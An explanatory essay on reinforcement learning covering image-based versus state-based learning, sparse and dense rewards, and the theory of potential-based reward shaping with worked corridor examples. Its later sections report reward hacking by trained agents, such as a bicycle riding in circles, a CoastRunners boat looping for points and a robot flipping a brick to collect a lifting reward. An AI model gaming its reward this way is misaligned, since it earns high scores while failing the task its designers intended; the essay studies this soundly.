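A single image doesn't show speed or acceleration, so the standard remedy is to give the agent a short stack of recent frames, as the Atari agents did. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) uses the last three colour images. These contain 63,504 numbers per decision, while the exact state of the most complicated body in the same set of tasks, a simulated dog, can be described with 223.

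Three frames are enough when the camera shows the whole scene, as in most standard control tasks. They don't help with a cup that has been out of view for a minute. To keep track of the cup, the agent needs a network with memory, and it has to learn from the reward what to remember. An agent given the exact state doesn't have this problem. Jain and colleagues gave their navigation and furniture agents networks with memory, and the agents still failed on terminal rewards. Scores on the standard tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well a robot will do when it has to remember what it left in another room, as in the household benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K.

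### The price of an attempt

Images are slow to render and take up a lot of memory. Yarats and colleagues optimized their program for speed, and it processed 96 frames a second on one graphics card, or a million frames in about 2.9 hours. At that speed, one 1,200-step attempt at the cup table takes 12.5 seconds, and a million attempts take about 145 days. Simulators without images run much faster; an earlier gridworld version of the furniture task ran 16 times as fast as the visual one.

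Memory limits image-based training with methods such as PPO, which run very many copies of a simulation at once. You et al. get around this by rendering images for only a few copies. Each of these has several companion copies without images, which try slightly different actions from the same starting point. The companions' returns show which changes to the actions would have helped. A second network, which estimates how good each situation is, reads privileged state during training, while the policy sees only what real sensors would supply. Their agents learned tasks such as turning a cube in a robot hand within a few hours on one consumer graphics card.

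These savings matter only in simulation. A real robot's camera captures images without extra computation, but each attempt at the cup table takes two minutes on the robot.

### When the reward comes from a camera

So far, even the agents that saw only images got their rewards from the simulator, which knows exactly when a task is done. Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, looked at what happens when the reward has to come from images as well. They recorded ten successful demonstrations per task and labelled each frame as success or not. They then trained a network to estimate the probability of success from a picture, and compared four rewards:

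- **Dense:** minus the distance to the target, or minus the tilt for a pendulum.
- **Sparse:** 0 when the task is done and −1 otherwise.
- **Image-based dense:** the network's estimated probability of success, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.
- **Image-based sparse:** 0 if the estimate is at least one half and −1 otherwise.

They ran four learning algorithms. PPO failed on nearly every combination of task and reward, so the table below gives the average success rate of the other three. It also gives the success network's accuracy on new demonstrations.

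| Task | Accuracy of success network | Dense | Sparse | Image-based dense | Image-based sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pendulum | 100% | 98% | 86% | 98% | 71% |
| Push an object to a target | 99% | 93% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Reach a target, seven-joint arm | 95% | 89% | 84% | 65% | 58% |
| Reach a target, two-joint arm | 87% | 99% | 67% | 47% | 47% |

Relying on the network hurt the agents' performance more on tasks where it was worse at recognising success. With only four tasks this could be chance, but when Mohtasib and colleagues tried a weaker success network, it led to worse policies on the harder tasks. They traced much of the loss in the two reaching tasks to frames in which the arm hid the target. In those frames the network misjudged whether the arm had reached the target, so the agent received the wrong reward. Training also took nearly twice as long,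 because the network had to evaluate an image at every step.

Here the two handicaps added up without making each other worse. Averaged over the four tasks, performance was 13 percentage points lower with a sparse reward than with a dense one when the simulator supplied the reward, and 10 points lower when the success network did. Performance did not collapse as it did in GridToPix, probably because an attempt lasted only 100 steps and clumsy movements sometimes reach a nearby target. All four tasks also have a goal that one picture can usually show. Success is harder to judge with six cups in a bin, because the cups may hide one another. A large part of the work on learned rewards goes into building better success detectors.

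### How much of the gap has closed

Since about 2020, researchers have removed much of the added difficulty of learning from images on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. The agent balances poles, reaches for targets, or makes animal-like bodies stand and run. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

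Shifting the images at random takes little computation and made learning from them much easier. Yarats and colleagues pad each image by four pixels on every side, then cut out a piece of the original size at a random position. This moves the picture by up to four pixels, which should not change how good the situation is. Because the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, it can't just memorise the stored images. Their agent, DrQ-v2, learned most of the tasks in about eight hours on one graphics card. It was also the first agent without a world model to make a simulated humanoid walk from pixels.

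Another remedy is to give the network something to predict besides reward. The algorithm MR.Q, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains the compression with the loss

$$L = \lambda_R L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{next}} + \lambda_T L_{\text{end}}$$

The three terms measure how well the network predicts the next reward, the next embedding and whether the episode ends. Predicting the next embedding gives the network something to learn at every step, even if every reward is zero. But the network could do this well by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that embeddings can be predicted closely without being informative. Their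 algorithm, DR.Q, adds a term that encourages embeddings to carry information about what comes next.

Both papers tested one algorithm with exact state and with images, for a million frames each time. These are some of the scores:

| Task | MR.Q, state | MR.Q, images | DR.Q, state | DR.Q, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing up a pole, sparse reward | 798 | 797 | 805 | not tested |
| Reach a small target | 977 | 965 | 976 | 954 |
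| Four-legged walk | 963 | 833 | 969 | 927 |
| Dog, stand | 967 | 216 | 972 | 700 |
| Dog, walk | 916 | 77 | 950 | 201 |
| Humanoid, run | 200 | 1 | 465 | 1 |

Over all 28 tasks, MR.Q averaged 835 from state and 602 from images, but the gap varied widely by task. In 14 tasks, its score was at most 5% lower from images than from state. In eight, it was more than 75% lower. These were four tasks with the dog, three with the humanoid and one with a fish. With DR.Q, the gap was much smaller for the standing dog but larger for the running humanoid, because there DR.Q did better than MR.Q from state and no better from images. Lyu and colleagues ran only 12 of the tasks from images, because such runs require so much computing.

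The prediction tasks also help agents that learn from state instead of images. When the MR.Q researchers removed them, the average score fell by about 190 points with state inputs and only 70 with images, perhaps because scores on the hardest image tasks were already close to zero. Better vision also doesn't lead an agent to a distant reward. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, MR.Q averaged 50 points after ten million frames, and its creators say it isn't equipped for hard exploration.

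Most of the 28 tasks have dense rewards, so these results are limited evidence on whether shaping is needed. Tasks with sparse rewards are more relevant. DeepMind's *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* gives the agent auxiliary tasks to carry out instead of predictions to make. The agent practises changing its own sensor readings, for instance by making a touch sensor respond, while the reward for the real task stays sparse. It learned manipulation skills from scratch this way, using pixels and its own joint readings. Someone still has to choose which sensor readings are worth changing, which is a mild form of shaping.

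The strongest counter-evidence comes from *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), which uses neither extra tasks nor extra rewards. They argue that badly designed networks cause much of the trouble. In the network that DrQ-v2 made standard, many units become nearly inactive during training, and the weights keep growing until learning becomes unstable. Kim and colleagues added layers that keep the signals in a fixed range, penalised large weights, and changed how the network represents value. The new network is smaller and trains slightly faster.

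They tested it on three tasks for a simulated 24-joint hand, including opening a door and hammering a nail, with sparse rewards and only images as input. After a million frames, success averaged 73%, although results for the hammer varied a lot between runs. The best earlier method learned nothing useful in as many frames, even with the robot's joint readings as an extra input. But these episodes last only 100 to 200 steps, and each action is held for two, so the hand makes at most 100 decisions per episode, compared with 1,200 for the cup robot. Kim and colleagues say that learning from images still does worse than learning from exact state on the dog and humanoid tasks.

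### A separate cause or a multiplier

Images can stop an agent from learning even when the reward is dense. The humanoid scores are one example, and a chasing game is another. In the game, Jain and colleagues rewarded three pursuers for bumping into their prey and penalised them for being far from it. Agents that received a list of positions and speeds reached an average reward of 65. Agents that saw a picture of the field from above stayed at −28 through three million steps, although nothing in the picture was hidden. The third premise of the argument for shaping mentions only rare rewards, so it understates how much harder images make learning.

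Most of these failures, though, happen because learning from images takes more experience than the agent was given. DrQ-v2 did learn to make the humanoid walk, but it scored only 2 on that task after a million frames in the MR.Q comparison, so it must have needed far more experience to succeed. After the same number of frames, DrQ-v2 scored 43 on the task of making a dog stand, while MR.Q scored 216 and DR.Q scored 700. Hidden objects are the exception, because more training can't recover information that none of the agent's images contained.

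When rewards are sparse, learning from images mainly multiplies the amount of training already needed. The factor is small for balancing a pole on a cart but was prohibitively large for navigation in 2021. The results with the simulated hand suggest that some of that increase was probably due to the networks and algorithms of the time. A dense reward reduces the training needed by giving the vision network more to learn from. Prediction tasks, a teacher with privileged state, and a better network also reduce it, and they don't require anyone to decide what counts as progress. However, these three alternatives don't make an agent that explores at random more likely to reach its first success.

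## What a shaped reward changes, and what it should leave alone

Shaping makes a first success more likely by paying the agent for progress along the way. The designer replaces the task reward $R$ with

$$R' = R + F$$

where $F$ is the extra term. The agent trains on $R'$, but the designer judges it on $R$. If the best policies under $R'$ are also the best under $R$, the extra term affects only how the agent learns. If they differ, the designer has changed the task, probably without meaning to.

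### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point and earn reward on part of every lap. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted.

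The same thing happens in a corridor of five squares. The agent starts in square 1, moves left or right, and gets a task reward of 1 for entering square 5, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects bonuses worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and a task reward worth 0.729, or 4.17 in total. An agent that walks to square 4 and then moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever collects 6.16, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

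A smaller bonus $b$ would do no harm here. From square 4, finishing is worth $1 + b$ and going back and forth is worth about $4.74b$, so finishing is still worth more if $b$ is below 0.27. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02. On a real task, the designer would not know the limit.

A safer scheme also charges the agent for retreating. Give each square a number $\Phi$, called its *potential*, equal to minus its distance from the goal: −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Then set the extra reward for each move to the discounted change in potential:

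$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

| Squares | Extra reward, moving right | Extra reward, moving left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.0 | episode over |

On the straight route, the extra rewards have a discounted total of 1.3 + 1.08 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 4. An agent that goes from square 1 to 2, back to 1, and then on to the goal also gets exactly 4 in extra rewards. The detour only delays the task reward, reducing its discounted value from 0.729 to 0.590, so the straight route is again the best one.

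### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra term of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

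The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel, and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so if the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ on every route. In the corridor that is 4, even for an agent that never arrives, because $\gamma^N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows.

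*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, though people sometimes say it earns none. In the corridor, a step forward and a step back earn 1.3 − 0.54 = 0.76. But the loop also postpones the remaining extra rewards by two steps, which reduces their value from 4 to 3.24 and exactly cancels the gain.

The theorem also holds for the value of each action, which is what Q-learning estimates. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, sets out the proof. The best achievable values satisfy

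$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the same equation for the shaped reward $R + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action stays the best. In square 3, where the potential is −2, the value of moving right rises from 0.9 to 2.9 and the value of moving left rises from 0.729 to 2.729, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

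Ng and colleagues considered agents that know the state, but a robot with a camera doesn't know it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the sum cancels on every individual route, so the guarantee also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. A designer can therefore compute the potential from the exact cup positions in a simulator while the policy receives only images.

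### The last state and the converse

The argument fails if the potential isn't zero when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential zero, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for reaching the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for reaching the second, so it prefers the first for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, even though that state has no task reward. Treating the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this. If the potential had been rising until then, the last step cancels the shaping reward the agent has collected.

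Müller and Kudenko say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't apply it in that case. In their tasks, with a limit of 324 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the leftover term was at most 4% of the largest potential. For the cup robot, with a limit of 1,200 steps and $\gamma = 0.999$, it could be 30%.

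Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task's dynamics and rewards, any other extra term that depends only on the current transition may make a worse policy the best one. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular task, as the small bonus in the corridor shows. Rescaling the whole reward also preserves the best policies. Skalse and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by working out all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

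To use that freedom, the designer has to know the task well. For example, the first shaped reward for the table gives a bonus of 0.02 for lifting a cup. A robot that holds the last cup over the bin can let go and earn 1.1, the task reward plus 0.1 for the cup, or it can first put the cup on the table and pick it up again, which earns another 0.02 but delays the 1.1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the extra lift increases the discounted return if it takes fewer than 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds. A potential of 0.02 while the gripper holds a cup would remove the problem, because the robot would lose the 0.02 when it let go.

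### A good potential is already a rough solution

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what a potential does to learning. He compared two Q-learning agents that store a separate value for every state and action. One receives the extra rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its starting values is higher by $\Phi(s)$. After a step, the second agent's error is

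$$r + \gamma\big(\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big)$$

This rearranges to $r + F + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, which is the first agent's error. Given the same experience, the two agents therefore always make the same updates. Their values differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state, so they also behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing values. Most rules do this, including the usual one, which takes the highest-valued action but occasionally picks a random one.

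A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and the ideal guess is the true value. In the corridor, the ideal potentials are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Counting the task reward, every step right then earns exactly 0 and every step left earns a penalty. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, but writing down these potentials requires having already solved the corridor.

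In practice the guess is cruder. Klassen describes a test from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid must visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. Ng and colleagues estimated how far the agent still had to go from the number of stages completed and a rough length for the whole trip. For the table, the designer would count the cups still outside the bin. That count wouldn't help the robot learn how to grasp a cup, so the designer would have to add the distance to the nearest cup, then perhaps the angle of the gripper. Each addition makes learning easier by supplying more of the solution.

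A poor guess can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if starting values are too low, an agent may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time. If they are too high, the agent tries everything, much as R-MAX does, and avoids that exponential delay in tasks without randomness.

### How much shaping helps

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated how much experience a good estimate of state values can save. They assume that the designer supplies a rough estimate $\tilde V$ of each state's true value, and that the true value is never more than $\beta$ times the estimate. They start from an algorithm that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, then shrink the bonus in states with low estimates and cap the algorithm's own value for each state at $\beta \tilde V$. The cap matters more, because once an action looks worse than the best alternative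 even at the highest value the cap allows, the agent stops taking it and no longer visits states it could reach only through that action.

They measure the result by regret, the total reward the agent misses while learning. Over $T$ episodes, the main term in their upper bound grows, apart from logarithms, as

$$H \beta \tilde V_{\max} \sqrt{S_{\text{remain}}\, A\, T}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $A$ the number of actions, $\tilde V_{\max}$ the largest estimate and $S_{\text{remain}}$ the number of states the estimate could not rule out. Without the hint, the bound contains the total number of states and a factor of $H^2$. Part of the saving in $H$ is less impressive than it looks for a sparse task. If the only reward is a single 1 for success, everyone already knows that no state is worth more than 1.

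In simulated mazes, the hint helped much more when the agent started in the middle of two corridors, one of them irrelevant, than when it started at the end of a single corridor. This makes sense because a single corridor leaves the agent little to rule out. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) had similarly attributed the benefit to shaping rewards that focus exploration on a critical region of the task.

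Gupta and colleagues made their hints by randomly scaling the true values, so the experiments show how much a rough solution helps someone who already has one. Their mazes are small enough to list every state. They also put the hint into the bonus and the cap instead of adding a potential-based reward, so the bound does not directly apply to Ng and colleagues' formula.

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tested shaping on tasks closer to the cup table in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks, first with a reward only for success and then with a carefully shaped one. They used a policy-gradient method and gave the policy the exact positions of the hand and the objects. The table gives the simulated robot time the hand needed to reach 90% success.

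| Task | Shaped reward | Sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move a ball to a target | 98 hours | never |
| Drive a nail with a hammer | 50 hours | never |
| Unlatch and open a door | 16 hours | never |
| Turn a pen to a given angle | 96 hours | 322 hours |

Each attempt lasted two seconds, so 98 hours is about 176,000 attempts. With the sparse reward, random exploration never succeeded at the first three tasks. It did sometimes turn the pen to the right angle, and on that task, shaping only made learning about three times faster.

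The shaped reward had its own problems. A second algorithm, DDPG, failed with it despite extensive tuning. The policies that worked held objects in odd ways, and one trained to move a ball of a single size and weight performed poorly with balls of other sizes and weights. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame these problems on the difficulty of turning a person's sense of how to do a task into a formula.

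The word "never" in the table applies to the algorithms of 2017. Kim and colleagues' simulated hand has since learned to open doors and drive nails from sparse rewards alone. Shaping was the practical way to get these skills at the time, but the tasks did not strictly require it.

### Potentials and deep networks

Wiewiora's result covers agents that store a separate value for each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing one value also changes others. The theorem of Ng and colleagues still applies to networks, because it concerns which policies are best and not how the agent finds them. It doesn't establish whether a network learns faster with a potential, and recent experimental results on that are mixed.

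In the corridor, an agent in square 1 that walks into the wall on its left stays where it is and receives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-4) + 4 = 0.4$. If its starting values are all zero and it tries this action first, it will learn a positive value for the action and keep repeating it until a random action takes it the other way. Adding 4 to every potential except the goal's removes this reward, but the agent then receives −3 from the shaping and 1 from the task when it steps into the goal. The best policy is the same in both versions, though the rewards the agent receives early in training are very different.

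Müller and Kudenko studied such shifts systematically. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose starting values were 1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps, even with the ideal potential. They derived the shift that compensates for the starting values and for any constant reward per step, then tested shifts with DQN on two classic control problems. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. With the car's speed as the potential, only two of the shifts tested produced reliable solutions, and the better one exactly cancels the lost point. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts in the wrong direction kept the agent's score close to zero.

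Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most careful test, with 160 training runs and the main comparisons fixed in advance. A PPO agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid while seeing only a small area around itself. A wall divided the grid in one task and a strip of lava in the other, each with a single gap. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest walkable path, and tried a bonus for approaching the goal with no penalty for retreating. The table gives the average success rate after three million steps.

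| Extra reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |
| Bonus for approaching only | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The approach bonus failed in all 20 runs, with agents going in loops as the bicycle did. The shortest-path potential sped up learning on the lava task with both views, though the evidence for the larger view is borderline. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit on that task, as might be expected, since it often points straight at the lava. The program had to solve each maze first to compute the shortest-path potential.

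The agent also died more often with the shaping potential. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential rises to zero. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that rise earns the agent 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying brings no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, so it is never the best policy, but early in training the agent responds to the immediate reward. With the larger view, it died in 53% of its early episodes with shaping, against 23% without.

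The 68% in the table is an average over ten runs, seven of which did well and three of which never learned. The failed agents walked in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, the same one the corridor agent gets at the wall. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed, and they don't know why. The experiments used small grids and a single PPO configuration, so the failure rate may not carry over to other settings, but the theorem does not rule out this kind of failure.

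Other work tries to spare the designer from writing the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to estimate how close a state is to the goal. The model's mistakes can slow learning, but by the theorem they cannot change which policy is best. This holds even if the estimates change during training, as long as the potential is zero at the end of each episode.

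### Why engineers use other terms

According to Gupta and colleagues, designers rarely use the guarantee that has been available since 1999, and most practical rewards are hand-made formulas that may bias the result.

One reason is that designers sometimes want to change the task. The dense reward for the cup table includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the robot's action and favors gentle movements. If the designer wants gentle movements, that penalty belongs in the task reward, and a term that did not change which policies are best would be pointless.

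A less obvious reason is that the formula can give the wrong sign for small steps. With a positive potential, Müller and Kudenko show, an improvement earns a positive extra reward only if it exceeds

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the cup robot's potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a good run of 1,200 steps, or about 0.00083 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward is negative for every step after the first 8% of the run, even though the robot is doing everything right. With $\gamma = 0.999$, this happens only in the last 17%. Negative potentials instead reward the robot for standing still or drifting slightly backwards. These extra rewards cancel over a whole episode, but a network that is just starting to learn does so mostly from individual steps.

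Rewarding the agent for being in a good state is simpler. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) contrasts this direct approach, which gives the agent the value of $\Phi$ as a reward at every step, with the potential-based one, which rewards improvement. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, used a typical direct reward for a simulated arm that had to touch a block. At each step the arm received $1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the block in metres, or the full 1 if it was within 3 centimetres.

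This reward is safe only if the episode continues after the touch, as it evidently did in their experiments, where the totals reached well over 100. If the first touch ended the episode, the arm would do better to hover near the block. At 4 centimetres, it would earn 0.62 per step, or 6.2 in total with their discount factor of 0.9, compared with 1 for touching the block. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) raises the same concern about rewards written by language models. Bonuses that recur at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for a milestone avoids that, but it can still change which route is best.

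A 2015 method converts any existing reward into a potential-based one, using potentials that depend on the action and the time as well as the state. The conversion was meant to preserve the best policy, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work found it does not always do so.

Designers can also remove the extra reward during training. Luo and colleagues estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres, so their distance reward was slightly wrong. They trained the arm on it for a set number of episodes, then switched to a reward for touching alone. The final policy scored somewhat higher than one trained on the distance reward throughout, and it learned much faster than one trained only on touches. A more gradual method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, reduces the extra reward to zero by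 the end of training. Both methods depend on the agent finding the task reward before the extra reward is gone. If Randløv and Alstrøm had removed the bonus while their bicycle was still circling, the agent would have had no reward left to learn from.

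## How shaped rewards teach the wrong behaviour

A reward that matches exactly what designers want is often too sparse for an agent to learn from, while a shaped reward that it can learn from usually differs slightly from what they want. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives an example of each problem. When OpenAI trained its agent for the video game Dota 2 on wins and losses alone, the agent learned about ten times more slowly than with a shaped reward. Sony rewarded its agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect that reward without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

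### High reward, wrong result

The Gran Turismo agent is a mild case of reward hacking, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call such behaviour "specification gaming" in their paper *Specification gaming*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that both terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

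Two other failures can look like reward hacking. If the cup robot waves its arm about until time runs out, it has failed to learn, and its reward is low. If it lifts the same cup again and again to collect the lifting bonus, it is hacking the reward, because it earns a high reward while the cups stay on the table. Suppose instead that all the cups in training were red, and the robot learned to put red things in the bin. In training, it did what the designer wanted and earned full reward. If it then leaves white cups on the table in a new kitchen and throws away a tomato, it has generalised wrongly. The reward was correct, and the robot would earn little of it there.

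*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) formally defines a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. It proves that when the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Almost any shaped reward can therefore be hacked. The theorem does not establish how much damage a hack would do or whether training would find it.

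### A boat and a brick

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

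The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It learned to drive in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, and anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the agent an excellent racer.

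OpenAI's engineers used the game's score as the whole reward, rather than adding the points for targets to a reward for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues describe these points as a badly designed shaping reward, but one can equally say that the task reward itself was wrong.

In the second case, the designers wrote the reward themselves. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the agent received the exact positions of both bricks instead of images. They tried four rewards, each adding something to the one before:

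| Reward at each step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 if the bricks are stacked | Learned nothing |
| Also 0.25 if the first brick is off the table | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Also 0.125 if the gripper is near the first brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also amounts that grow as the gripper nears the first brick, and as the held brick nears the second | Learned to stack |

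The researchers ran into three unexpected failures while designing these terms. In one, the robot learned a grasp that earned the reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before gaining the stacking reward.

With the values in the table, stacking the brick is a better policy than holding it. If 100 steps remain, holding earns 25, while stacking after ten unrewarded steps earns 90. But a robot that has never stacked anything doesn't know this. When it starts to put the brick down, it experiences only the loss of 0.25 per step. A shaped reward can therefore trap an agent in a worse policy even when the best policy under that reward is the one the designer wanted.

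In the third failure, the robot flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The program was supposed to give the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. But the program measured the height from the wrong point, which according to Krakovna and colleagues was on the brick's bottom face. When the brick is upside down, that face is on top, so the robot could earn the reward without lifting the brick. They suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick, but such conditions only close loopholes that someone has already thought of.

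Popov and colleagues also trained agents on the exact reward, given only for stacking. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a controller they had trained earlier, so the robot was often only a few steps from success. Every agent learned the task within a million steps. This method avoids the conflict, but it requires someone or something that can already stack bricks.

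### Rewards by trial and error

Engineers usually deal with such failures by watching the trained agent, changing the reward and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way. The researchers then ran an experiment to test how well this method works.

The experiment used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task reward is 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry. The designer chooses only four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

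The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had studied or used RL. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the rest used a 4-by-4 grid.

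Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it and measuring how well that policy did on the real task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, and the rewards from the other 16 of the 30 participants misspecified the task.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being only hungry got 0.3, being only thirsty −0.35, and being both −1. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at nearly every step, even though the ranking sounds sensible. An agent that goes for food may have to walk nine steps each way, and it becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, so it spends much of its time at −1. Most participants (83%) chose rewards this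 way, by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time.

None of them needed to shape the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the task reward. Nevertheless, 97% did.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards, that is, chosen ones that worked only with a particular algorithm or settings. They looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layout. Using three standard algorithms, they compared each person's final reward with the ones they had rejected. In 15 cases (68%), a rejected reward did clearly better with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031.

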